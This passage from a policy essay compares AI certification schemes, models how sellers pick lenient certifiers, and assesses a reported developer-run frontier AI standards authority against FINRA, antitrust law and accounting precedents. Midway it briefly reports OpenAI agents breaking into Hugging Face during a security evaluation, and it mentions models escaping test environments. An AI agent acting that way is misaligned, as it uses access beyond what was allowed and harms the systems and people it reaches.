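A scheme owner can make its own requirements precise, but it can't control a rival scheme that covers the same ground more loosely. By late 2026, AI companies could choose from several schemes, including ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1, UL 3115 and STAR for AI. The American testing company UL Solutions uses UL 3115 for products that contain AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes STAR for AI.

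The newest standard is EN 18286, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026 (the draft was called prEN 18286). It is mainly for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement. It mostly covers one article of the AI Act, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is a bold one. Unlike with the other four standards, a provider that follows EN 18286 can claim a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, because the Commission cited it in the Official Journal with effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

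| Standard | Publisher | What the assessor examines | Who may certify | Cost of reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | An organisation's AI management system | Any certifier, accredited or not | 225 Swiss francs |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | A provider's quality management system for a defined set of AI systems | A notified body where the Act requires one; otherwise providers can assess themselves or hire a certifier | From €149.80 |
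| AIUC-1 | AIUC | An AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC, with an approved auditor | Free, in a public registry |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | Security and governance controls for AI services | Certifiers that meet the Alliance's requirements (level 2); level 1 is a self-assessment | Free to download |
| UL 3115 | UL Solutions | AI-based products, at present through documents only | UL Solutions | No confirmed price |

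The price of EN 18286 is for the German edition, which DIN (2026), Germany's national standards body, sells.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose because the standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's.

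The European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a staff presentation, gives fuller reasons. It compares the Act with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk, and lists four problems:

- different objectives and definitions;
- a focus on organisations, with little about products;
- much guidance and few requirements;
- gaps in technical coverage.

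The complaint about guidance fits ISO/IEC 23894 much better than ISO/IEC 42001, which contains plenty of requirements. The other three are more serious.

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so gains to the organisation don't count. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, also includes customers' expectations. If an employer likes a hiring tool that rejects every applicant who took time off to raise children, the employer's satisfaction doesn't count towards the tool's quality under the European definition.

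An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines an organisation, but an assessor using EN 18286 must check whether a provider's quality system keeps each AI system in line with the Act, from first design to retirement. *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a presentation for the certifier BSI, compares what Article 17 requires with what ISO/IEC 42001 provides. The last column below applies that comparison to an invented company that sells recruitment software and already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

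| Article 17 needs | ISO/IEC 42001 provides | The company would add |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | A plan that says which requirements apply to its screening tool and how it will show that the tool meets them |
| Design checks and tests for each system | Requirements for the process, and controls the company can select | Test results for the tool itself, and a rule that nobody releases a version that fails |
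| Data management | Controls the company can select | Compulsory procedures for the CVs it uses to train and test the tool |
| Monitoring after sale | A review of the organisation's performance | A way to collect evidence of how the tool treats applicants at its customers' offices |
| Reports of serious incidents | Nothing | A procedure for telling the authorities |
| Communication with authorities | Nothing | Named staff and a procedure for answering questions |

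The company would also need technical documentation and instructions for use. It could keep much of what it has on leadership, planning, staff competence, document control and internal review, where Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high. Providers now have until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

*EN 18286* (2026), from SGS, another certifier, calls the two standards "highly complementary" and describes EN 18286 as a valuable next step for companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001. BSI and SGS both sell services for both standards, so they benefit when clients adopt both. But *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reached a similar view in 2024. It found that ISO/IEC 42001 has the wrong objectives for the Act but contains some clauses that a European standard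 could reuse.

EN 18286 can't replace ISO/IEC 42001 either, because it is for providers. A hospital that only uses other companies' AI can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Some providers would also struggle to apply EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues estimate that for a provider with no high-risk systems, about 47% of the clauses work as written, 37% need reinterpretation, and 16% lose their meaning because they depend on legal duties the provider doesn't have.

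A company that follows both standards still hasn't covered all of the Act's requirements. EN 18286 covers the quality system. Separate European standards, which were still drafts in July 2026, will cover risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Peter Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, accuses the Commission of pressing ahead with European standards instead of looking for existing international ones that would do. The comparison with Article 17 suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 would not have been enough as it stood. But Brown has a point about duplication, because a short European supplement containing only the missing parts, rather than a second management standard, would have spared certificate holders from reading two texts on leadership and document control.

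### Choosing the most lenient scheme that buyers accept

A provider of high-risk AI in Europe can't use a lenient private scheme to avoid the EU AI Act. Elsewhere, a company can often choose which certificate to show its customers. Economists use the term "forum shopping" for seeking the body most likely to decide in one's favour.

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes the choice of certifier as a game in three steps. A sponsor, such as a company with a new product, picks a certifier. The certifier studies the product and gives an opinion, perhaps after demanding changes to its price or features. Users then decide whether to adopt the product. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve the product, but its approval is more persuasive. According to the summary in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*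 (Gill and Sgroi, 2011), the main result is that the sponsor prefers the certifier most biased in the sponsor's favour whose approval would still persuade users to adopt the product.

Suppose that half of all AI agents are safe and that sellers don't know in advance whether theirs is. Two schemes, A and B, both pass every safe agent. A also passes 60% of the unsafe ones, and B passes 20% of them. If 100 agents apply to each scheme, the results are:

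| | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agents certified | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe agents certified | 30 | 10 |
| Chance that a certified agent is safe | 62.5% | 83.3% |

If a share *s* of products is safe, and a scheme certifies all the safe products and a share *f* of the unsafe ones, the chance that a certified product is safe is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

A buyer who needs to be at least 60% sure that an agent is safe will accept either certificate. Sellers then choose A, which gives each of them an 80% chance of passing instead of 60%. If buyers insist on 80%, they reject A's certificate and sellers have to use B. For every 100 agents, the stricter requirement keeps another 20 unsafe ones off the market, although neither scheme has changed its rules. With more schemes to choose from, sellers would pick one closer to the most lenient that buyers accept. A buyer who needs 80% would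 accept a scheme that passes up to 25% of unsafe agents, and one who needs 60% would accept up to two-thirds.

Buyers accept lenient certification more readily when agents already have a good reputation. If 75% of agents were safe, an agent with A's certificate would have an 83% chance of being safe, and even the demanding buyers would accept it. Lerner and Tirole likewise find that more attractive standards lead to friendlier certifiers and fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, found the same pattern among real standards bodies. Those oriented towards sponsors demanded fewer concessions, and better standards tended to go to friendlier bodies. These correlations come from technology standards, so they are only indirect evidence about safety certificates.

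The buyers in my example know how strict each scheme is. A company choosing an AI agent usually doesn't, because nobody knows what share of unsafe agents each scheme lets through. If buyers mistake an A certificate for a B certificate, sellers can use A even when buyers want to be 80% sure.

Secret rejections make the problem worse. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, find conditions under which sellers first try a demanding certifier that doesn't disclose rejections, then apply to an easier one if rejected. In the example, all 40 agents that B rejects are unsafe. If their sellers then apply to A, and A judges them afresh, it will pass 24 of them. Only 50 of the 84 certified agents (59.5%) will then be safe, so a buyer who accepts either certificate would miss the 60% target and be worse off than if only the lenient scheme existed. Publishing rejections would warn buyers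 about these second attempts, but some sellers might then avoid B for fear of a public failure.

Competition doesn't always favour the lenient scheme, though. Gill and Sgroi find that a seller who can set its price after the test result chooses either the toughest test available or the softest. Passing a tough test lets the seller charge much more. The toughest test is the better choice when buyers start out sceptical and have little information of their own, as they may with a new kind of AI agent. When buyers are already well informed, the seller prefers the softest test. The result again assumes that buyers know how tough the test was.

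### What competition gains and costs

AIUC's releases come out quarterly, while formal standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. But the ITU warns that a patchwork of faster, unofficial frameworks leads to inconsistency and a risk of forum shopping. The ITU writes formal standards itself, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the model supports its concern.

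Competition also lets certifiers try different methods, which is useful because nobody yet knows which kind of assessment best predicts whether an AI system will behave safely. UL Solutions reviews documents, AIUC attacks agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance builds on audits that companies already undergo. If someone recorded the failures of certified products by scheme, buyers could eventually learn which approach worked. They couldn't make that comparison if a single method were compulsory.

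Competition between standards protects against capture when an industry is trying to keep a competitor out of the market. If builders and inspectors had accepted a second electrical code, the steel companies that packed the fire association's meeting could not have shut out plastic conduit so easily. But a developer that wants weaker safety rules needs to capture only one scheme whose certificate its customers accept, so more schemes give it more chances.

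Repeated audits are the most visible cost. ISO/IEC 42001 certification costs an estimated £8,000 to £50,000 or more in Britain. If two other certificates cost about the same, a company that needed all three would pay £24,000 to £150,000 or more, plus its employees' time. This would be a minor expense for a large developer but a noticeable one for a start-up with ten employees. *AI Standards and Certification Programmes in a Competitive Global Landscape* (Shankar and Dawson, 2024) adds that small organisations find it hard even to keep up with the number of schemes, let alone implement them.

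Buyers have to work out what each mark means. A company can appear in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry after answering a questionnaire about itself. It gets an extra badge if software validates the answers, but this still doesn't involve a third-party audit. At the next level, a certifier has assessed the company. UL Solutions said in an interview that it delivers its AI certification services "entirely through document review", though a buyer might assume that the certificate involves tests because the company is famous for testing products.

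Even certifiers can add to the confusion. The EU AI Act lets many providers of high-risk AI assess themselves, but one of BSI's slides on EN 18286 wrongly says that any provider or deployer of such AI in the EU will need a third-party assessment. A customer who believed the slide could pay for an audit that the law doesn't require.

### Ways to reduce the overlap

The easiest remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one text with those of another. NIST has published one between its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One item in the framework is that an organisation should decide how much risk management it needs, based on its tolerance for risk. NIST matches this item with three clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, on general planning, risk assessment and risk treatment. It also matches the assessment and treatment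 clauses with the framework's next item, on setting transparent policies. Because the requirements don't match one to one, an auditor can't check off one text simply by working through the other.

The Cloud Security Alliance released a mapping of its own controls to ISO/IEC 42001 in 2025, and EN 18286 was drafted with an annex that maps its clauses to the same standard. Adam Leon Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the drafters deliberately used such tables instead of binding references to other standards, which leaves companies free to choose how they comply. It also means that a company can't use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to prove that it meets the matching clause of EN 18286.

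Crosswalks between standards don't show how strict each requirement is. Two clauses may both cover data quality, but one may let the company choose its controls while the other demands a test. Reducing a crosswalk to a percentage makes this worse. The Art of Service, a vendor, calculates that evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 already covers 17 of 43 "controls" in the AI Act, or 39.5%, and charges $299 for a report that names them. That percentage depends on how the vendor divided up the Act, which is not itself a list of 43 controls. In Naderi and colleagues' narrower comparison with Article 17 of the Act, ISO/IEC 42001 partly meets three of six needs and fully meets none, which someone could report as either 50% or zero.

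Crosswalks are still useful for finding evidence that a second auditor can reuse. The consultancy risk3sixty makes this case for AIUC-1 in *AIUC-1 Everything You Need to Get Certified*, noting that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 programme may already have much of the foundation but need deeper controls for agents. If the second and third audits in the earlier calculation could each reuse 40% of the work, the total cost would fall from £24,000–£150,000 to about £17,600–£110,000. Crosswalks also need updating whenever either standard changes, which is hard when one changes every quarter.

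With mutual recognition, each scheme accepts the other's certificates. This saves the most money because it removes the second audit, but it gives up the stricter scheme's standards. If B recognised A's certificates, every seller would get certified by A and exchange that certificate for B's. A B certificate would then mean a 62.5% chance of safety instead of 83.3%.

Partial recognition avoids this because the second scheme accepts what the first has checked and assesses only the rest. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) lets certifiers assess the Alliance's AI controls as part of an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 audit. This seems the best arrangement for private schemes, although a buyer should ask which ISO/IEC standard a company used, because the ISO/IEC 27001 route doesn't require a certified AI management system.

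The Alliance's registry lists AIUC-1 marks, which is much weaker than recognising them. A listing helps buyers find the certificate but doesn't excuse its holder from any audit.

Europe could also reduce the overlap by adopting international texts unchanged, which the Commission says it prefers to do where they fit the law. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is on its way to becoming a European standard. Companies that trade worldwide would then have one text for their management system. But adoption doesn't fix the mismatch with Article 17, and buyers might mistake the European version for an AI Act standard.

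Shared texts also depend on cooperation between standards bodies. After CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025, the international AI committee paused parallel development of standards with them, according to Brown. He saw three possible outcomes: reconciliation, separate European standards, or limited cooperation under closer supervision by the Commission. Europe seems to be combining separate standards, such as EN 18286, with cooperation, such as the adoption of ISO/IEC 42001.

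Finally, a government can choose one standard. The EU has done a mild version of this by citing EN 18286. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply with Article 17 unless the authorities show otherwise. A provider may still comply in another way, but it then has to prove that it does. Most companies will probably follow the standard because that is easier. Everyone then knows which text matters, but there are fewer experiments. A mistake in the chosen standard also spreads to every company that follows it, and an industry that wants to weaken the rules knows which committee to join.

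Lerner and Tirole are sceptical of intervention. In their model, regulation can't improve on private choices when a standard is only mildly attractive, and partial regulation reduces welfare when the standard is attractive. However, the model includes only sponsors, certifiers and users. It leaves out third parties, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI tool or the victim of a cyberattack carried out with an AI agent. Buyers may accept a 62.5% chance of safety if other people bear most of the harm, which is a good reason for a government to demand more.

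Shankar and Dawson suggest a lighter approach, in which governments name the schemes they consider important and refer to them in guidelines and purchasing rules. A health service that accepted only B's certificate would force its suppliers to use B without banning A for anyone else. Its officials would first have to find out which scheme was stricter, perhaps by submitting agents with known flaws to both.

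## Can AI developers run their own standards authority?

The leading AI developers control none of the certification schemes on sale in late 2026. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been working on a standards body for the most capable models, including their own. According to press reports, it would set rules for testing and incident reporting, and decide which outside auditors are fit to inspect AI companies.

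### From a proposal to a plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. AI companies would fund the body, which would vet their models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which is funded by the American brokerage firms it polices and supervised by the government.

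The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a process in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first. Once the process had been shown to work, no developer could deploy a frontier model in the United States without going through it.

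The White House was soon considering a similar body, an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began meeting regularly in July, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026). At that time they wanted a public-private body under federal oversight.

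That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, which had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer. The fullest public account of what followed is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, written for a Chinese financial news site. It attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

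On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. None of them appeared to have announced a launch by early December, so the details may have changed.

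Little of this is on the record. Hassabis published his proposal under his own name. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on his idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name, the launch date, the planned functions and the absence of government oversight all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Other outlets took these details from the same report, so their coverage doesn't confirm them. The Next Web, which published Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), said it had not verified the story.

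### What makes FINRA's rules binding

FINRA is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for brokers, licenses them, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). But much of its power comes from the government. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that regulate their own members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must now belong to FINRA.

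FINRA must normally file proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and approves them only if they are consistent with the securities laws. A rule fails this test if it burdens competition more than those laws require. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules itself, inspect FINRA and remove its officers.

If a brokerage firm misleads its customers, FINRA can investigate and then fine, suspend or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Expulsion usually closes the business, so the courts take the SEC's review of it seriously. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities in a fast-track case until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

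| Feature | FINRA | The reported AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Federal securities law | Lacks one |
| Compulsory membership | Nearly all firms that trade for the public | Lacks it; the terms of voluntary membership are undecided |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Unstated |
| Government supervision | The SEC | Lacks it |
| Approval of rules | The SEC, after public comment | Lacks government approval; any public consultation is unstated |
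| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Unstated |
| Appeals | The SEC, then a federal court | Lacks a government appeal; any internal appeal is unstated |
| Industry funding | Member fees | Unstated, though Hassabis proposed it |

The plan lacks the features that force a reluctant firm to obey, whereas a broker that defies FINRA can lose its whole business. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million a day more than the old one. A 30-day review that delays the launch by the full 30 days would cost the developer $300 million. The developer will accept that delay only if defying the authority would cost even more, perhaps because customers would leave or Congress would respond with a stricter law.

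Experience in other industries also suggests that voluntary schemes need enforcement. American chemical companies started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, with no outside checks or formal penalties in its early years. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the programme's members were cutting pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. The nuclear industry has a better record with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Its inspectors grade each plant, and the grades affect insurance premiums. But a federal regulator also inspects those plants and can shut them down.

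A self-regulator can fail even under government supervision. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, and the SEC missed it too. Madoff ran the fraud through an investment-advice business that was largely outside FINRA's jurisdiction. An AI authority could have a similar gap if it covered models on sale but not those that developers use internally.

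The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has taken an approach closer to FINRA's. The AI safety standards it proposed to the SEC would require annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). Stock exchanges regulate themselves under the same federal law as FINRA, so outsiders can comment on the proposal and the SEC can reject it. But a company that dislikes an exchange's listing rules can list its shares elsewhere.

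### How developers could bend each function

According to Stan, the authority would decide how companies test models before release, what they must disclose after a safety incident, and who qualifies as an outside auditor. It would also turn companies' existing promises about safety and security into specific standards.

AI companies that run their own standards authority could choose tests that their current models already pass, or leave out a danger that none of them wants to measure. The same risk arises when the authority turns developers' old promises into standards. If a developer has promised to hold back any model that could "meaningfully" help someone build a biological weapon, the authority has to decide how much help is meaningful. If three companies have made different promises, they might settle on the weakest. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy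 group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that developers have gone back on safety commitments over the past year.

The working group is still discussing whether the authority should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models, but 李 reports that some members of the group think the center may not have enough resources. Extra testing would be welcome, but if the authority both wrote and ran the tests, outsiders might not notice when a test was too easy.

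The effect of an incident-reporting rule depends heavily on its definitions. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. A rule that covered only released products might not have required OpenAI to report this. An authority run by developers could also allow long reporting deadlines or keep every report confidential among its members.

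A narrow definition of an incident would be harder to get away with if a government also collected reports. California already requires the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October a new body called the Super Intelligence Force asked Emil Michael to establish incident reporting mechanisms. Outsiders could compare the numbers if both the government and the standards authority published them, though developers might have to report the same event three times.

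Approving auditors is the most dangerous function for developers to control. An auditor that writes a harsh report normally risks losing one client, but if its clients also run the body that certifies auditors, it could lose its certification and, with it, all of its clients.

In the earlier example, refusing a certificate cost the certifier $300,000 on average and exposure would have cost it $5 million, so leniency paid when the chance of exposure was below 6%. Suppose the certifier also has a 10% chance of losing its approval if it refuses, and that its other clients are worth $5 million. Refusing then costs another $500,000 on average, and leniency pays when the chance of exposure is below 16%.

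The developers could punish auditors without doing so openly, by setting rules that would sound sensible. They could require auditors to have years of experience inside a frontier AI company, which favours the developers' former employees, or to carry more insurance than a non-profit can afford.

Large American audit firms once had a comparable system, in which they reviewed each other's work. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt, one of these reviews still gave Arthur Andersen a clean report. In 2002 Congress gave the job of inspecting these firms to a new board whose members the SEC appoints. The AI plan could go further than peer review, which only put auditors in charge of other auditors, by putting the companies being audited in charge.

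Much would depend on who ran the authority. The working group has reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, for senior posts. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano know the subject very well, but each would need to stay out of some decisions, because METR might want the authority's approval as an auditor and the OpenAI Foundation is tied to a company that the authority would assess.

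### When may rivals agree on safety rules?

American antitrust law generally allows competitors to write standards together, although most other agreements between them are suspect. Herbert Hovenkamp, a leading antitrust scholar, applied this law to AI in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026).

Courts judge a genuine standard by the "rule of reason", which means that they weigh its effects. A challenger has to show two things:

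- the participants have power over the market, meaning that they can restrict output or charge monopoly prices;
- the standard actually limits competition on price or quality.

A body that covers a whole industry usually meets the power test, so a case against an AI authority would probably depend on what the standard does. In the leading decision, *Eliason*, the court upheld the National Sanitation Foundation's rejection of one manufacturer's commercial refrigerator design because the foundation had set objectively reasonable requirements that manufacturers could read in advance. To win, the manufacturer would have had to show discrimination against its products, or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

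Members may also agree not to use a product that the body has found unsafe, which gives a private authority some power even without the government. For example, the three developers could agree that none of them will release a model that fails a published test for help with biological weapons. If competitors can take the same test on the same terms, the agreement looks much like *Eliason*.

Standard setting becomes exclusion when members use it to keep out a rival whatever the merits of its product. Steel companies did this when they packed an association's meeting to block plastic conduit. Hovenkamp notes that plastic conduit spread rapidly after the association reversed its position. An AI authority would run the same risk if it failed a competitor's model for a weakness that it tolerated in a member's.

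A collective slowdown is much harder to defend. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Hovenkamp thinks a "naked" agreement among companies to restrain innovation, meaning one that isn't part of a genuine standard, is unlikely to work. Federal courts have generally not supported such agreements, though a serious enough threat might persuade them. He also doubts that competitors would choose the right pace, because each wants to maximise its profits and together they would probably innovate much less than the public needs.

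A 1969 antitrust case should worry supporters of a slowdown. The US Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their cooperation as a way to deal with smog, and they settled without admitting guilt.

Some agreements fall between a safety standard and a slowdown. An agreement to stop training new models until January 2028 would restrict output directly. But if developers agreed to pause training any model that escaped its test environment until its developer fixed the fault, a court might see a safety standard that happens to cause delay. The second agreement is easier to defend because it addresses a specific danger and lets a company resume work once it has removed that danger.

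Government supervision could reduce the antitrust risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to two Texas firms without giving the firms a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim because the SEC had no power to review that decision. Twelve years later, in *Gordon*, it rejected a claim over the exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them. A purely private AI authority would be closer to the exchange's position in *Silver*. Even the shelved executive order might not have helped much, because the protection in *Gordon* came from a statute.

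A 2004 law offers more limited help by sparing qualifying standards bodies the usual triple damages if they notify the government of their work. To qualify, a body must be open and balanced, reach decisions by consensus and allow appeals. An authority controlled by three companies would struggle to meet those conditions. The law also protects only the standards body, not the companies that take part.

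### Small and open-weight developers

Testing and audits have large fixed costs, which burden small companies more. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. 财联社 reports that analysts are concerned about this burden on small companies, and cites earlier OECD warnings that high fixed costs and scarce computing power already make it hard to enter the AI market.

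Open-weight developers, who let anyone download and run their models, can't monitor every user or recall a model once people have copies. If the authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, it would in effect ban open weights at the frontier. A ban might be justified for some dangers because release is irreversible, but it would also remove a cheap competitor to the companies that wrote the rule. A fairer rule would specify the required result, such as a limit on how much help with a biological weapon the model gives after someone has tried to strip out its safeguards.

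Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men lead competitors of the three companies, so they have commercial reasons to object, but the three companies also have commercial reasons to proceed.

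According to 李, Meta and many open-weight developers would stay outside the first round of evaluations, though the authority's standards could cover them if their models became capable enough. This answers part of the objection about cost, but the three companies could also write the rules before those developers had a say, and then decide which models count as frontier models. Setting the threshold by measured capability and charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce the burden on small companies without exempting those with dangerous models.

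### Who should be in charge?

Developers have a strong case on expertise because they employ many of the people who know how to test frontier models. They also own the computers and unreleased models that the tests require. Hassabis argued that industry would have to provide most of the money to attract good engineers and pay for large-scale testing. Three companies can also agree on a test much faster than a legislature can pass a law, and Hovenkamp thinks legislation would be too political and too slow.

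Many in the industry would welcome self-regulation. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself on Safety* reports that founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week in October were enthusiastic about the White House's hands-off approach. Both groups stand to gain from light rules.

Critics accept that developers should contribute their knowledge but don't want them to have the final say. ARI says the standards in a federal framework must at minimum be mandatory, enforceable and ultimately set by government, not by developers alone. Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making the decisions in private, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. The poll shows demand for rules, but people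 who want them may disagree about who should write them.

In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to join a new effort on frontier AI standards, which is an open alternative to a developer-run authority. The committee in charge has to reach consensus under ANSI's rules, so it will probably take longer than three companies would, but it could use the companies' test methods as a first draft.

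The Council on Foreign Relations authors, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, think a body like FINRA could work if its designers get the details right. They want to separate three functions from the start, in structure and in funding. Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies could pay for shared testing tools, and evaluation would be separate from both. They also list problems that FINRA never had to solve:

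- its findings could be national secrets, and its access to unreleased models would make it a target for spies;
- foreign governments may not accept standards from an American body that industry pays for;
- developers can currently decide what evaluators may see;
- there is no settled science of how to assess a frontier model.

The paper dates from July, when federal supervision still seemed likely. The version reported in September would make the paper's condition on funding harder to meet, because without support from a government or a large foundation, the authority would probably get most of its money from the developers.

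Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, worries instead about presidential control. He wrote *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) just after Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis argues that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court decision in June, so a FINRA for AI that reported to a Treasury official would ultimately answer to the president too.

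One proposal is to give AI safety a written standard and independent auditors, on the model of international accounting. Accounting bodies founded the international standard-setter in 1973, and the profession ran it for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 the board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and received salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 public regulators from several jurisdictions jointly gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no power over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards.

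This is a better model than FINRA for a body that should be independent of the companies and the White House. But Gadinis goes too far in saying that accounting solved this problem 50 years ago. The club reformed because a regulator could refuse to recognise its work, and Enron exposed the failure of auditors nearly 30 years after the club was founded. The reformed board has also given in to political pressure. In October 2008, when European governments wanted relief for their banks, the board skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses.

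The three companies could adopt much of the accounting design without waiting for Congress. They could commit several years of funding in advance, so that none could threaten to withdraw it over a strict rule, and give outsiders control of appointments. They could also publish drafts and their replies to comments, and let an accreditation body that no AI developer controls approve auditors.

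## What changes when governments rely on private standards and certifiers?

A standards body that developers run themselves can offer a company little beyond a better reputation. A government can attach legal benefits to a certificate, such as permission to sell a product, a lighter burden of proof in a dispute with the authorities, or protection from lawsuits. Companies then have more to gain by influencing the standard or the certifier.

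Suppose a company sells $50 million of AI software a year in one country, and a voluntary certificate would raise its sales by 4%, or $2 million a year. If the country then bans sales without a certificate, all $50 million depends on having one, and the company can justify spending about 25 times as much to get it. It might spend the money on better engineering, or on lobbying and finding a lenient certifier.

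From the 1970s, American financial regulators used credit ratings from approved agencies to decide how much capital a brokerage needed and which securities a money-market fund could hold. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued that the agencies had come to sell "regulatory licenses". Investors needed high ratings to satisfy the rules even if they learned nothing from them, so an agency could lose credibility without losing much business. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

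Certificates can also become more trustworthy when the law relies on them, because a government that licenses certifiers can re-check their work and close bad certifiers, which private customers seldom can.

### How a European standard gets its legal effect

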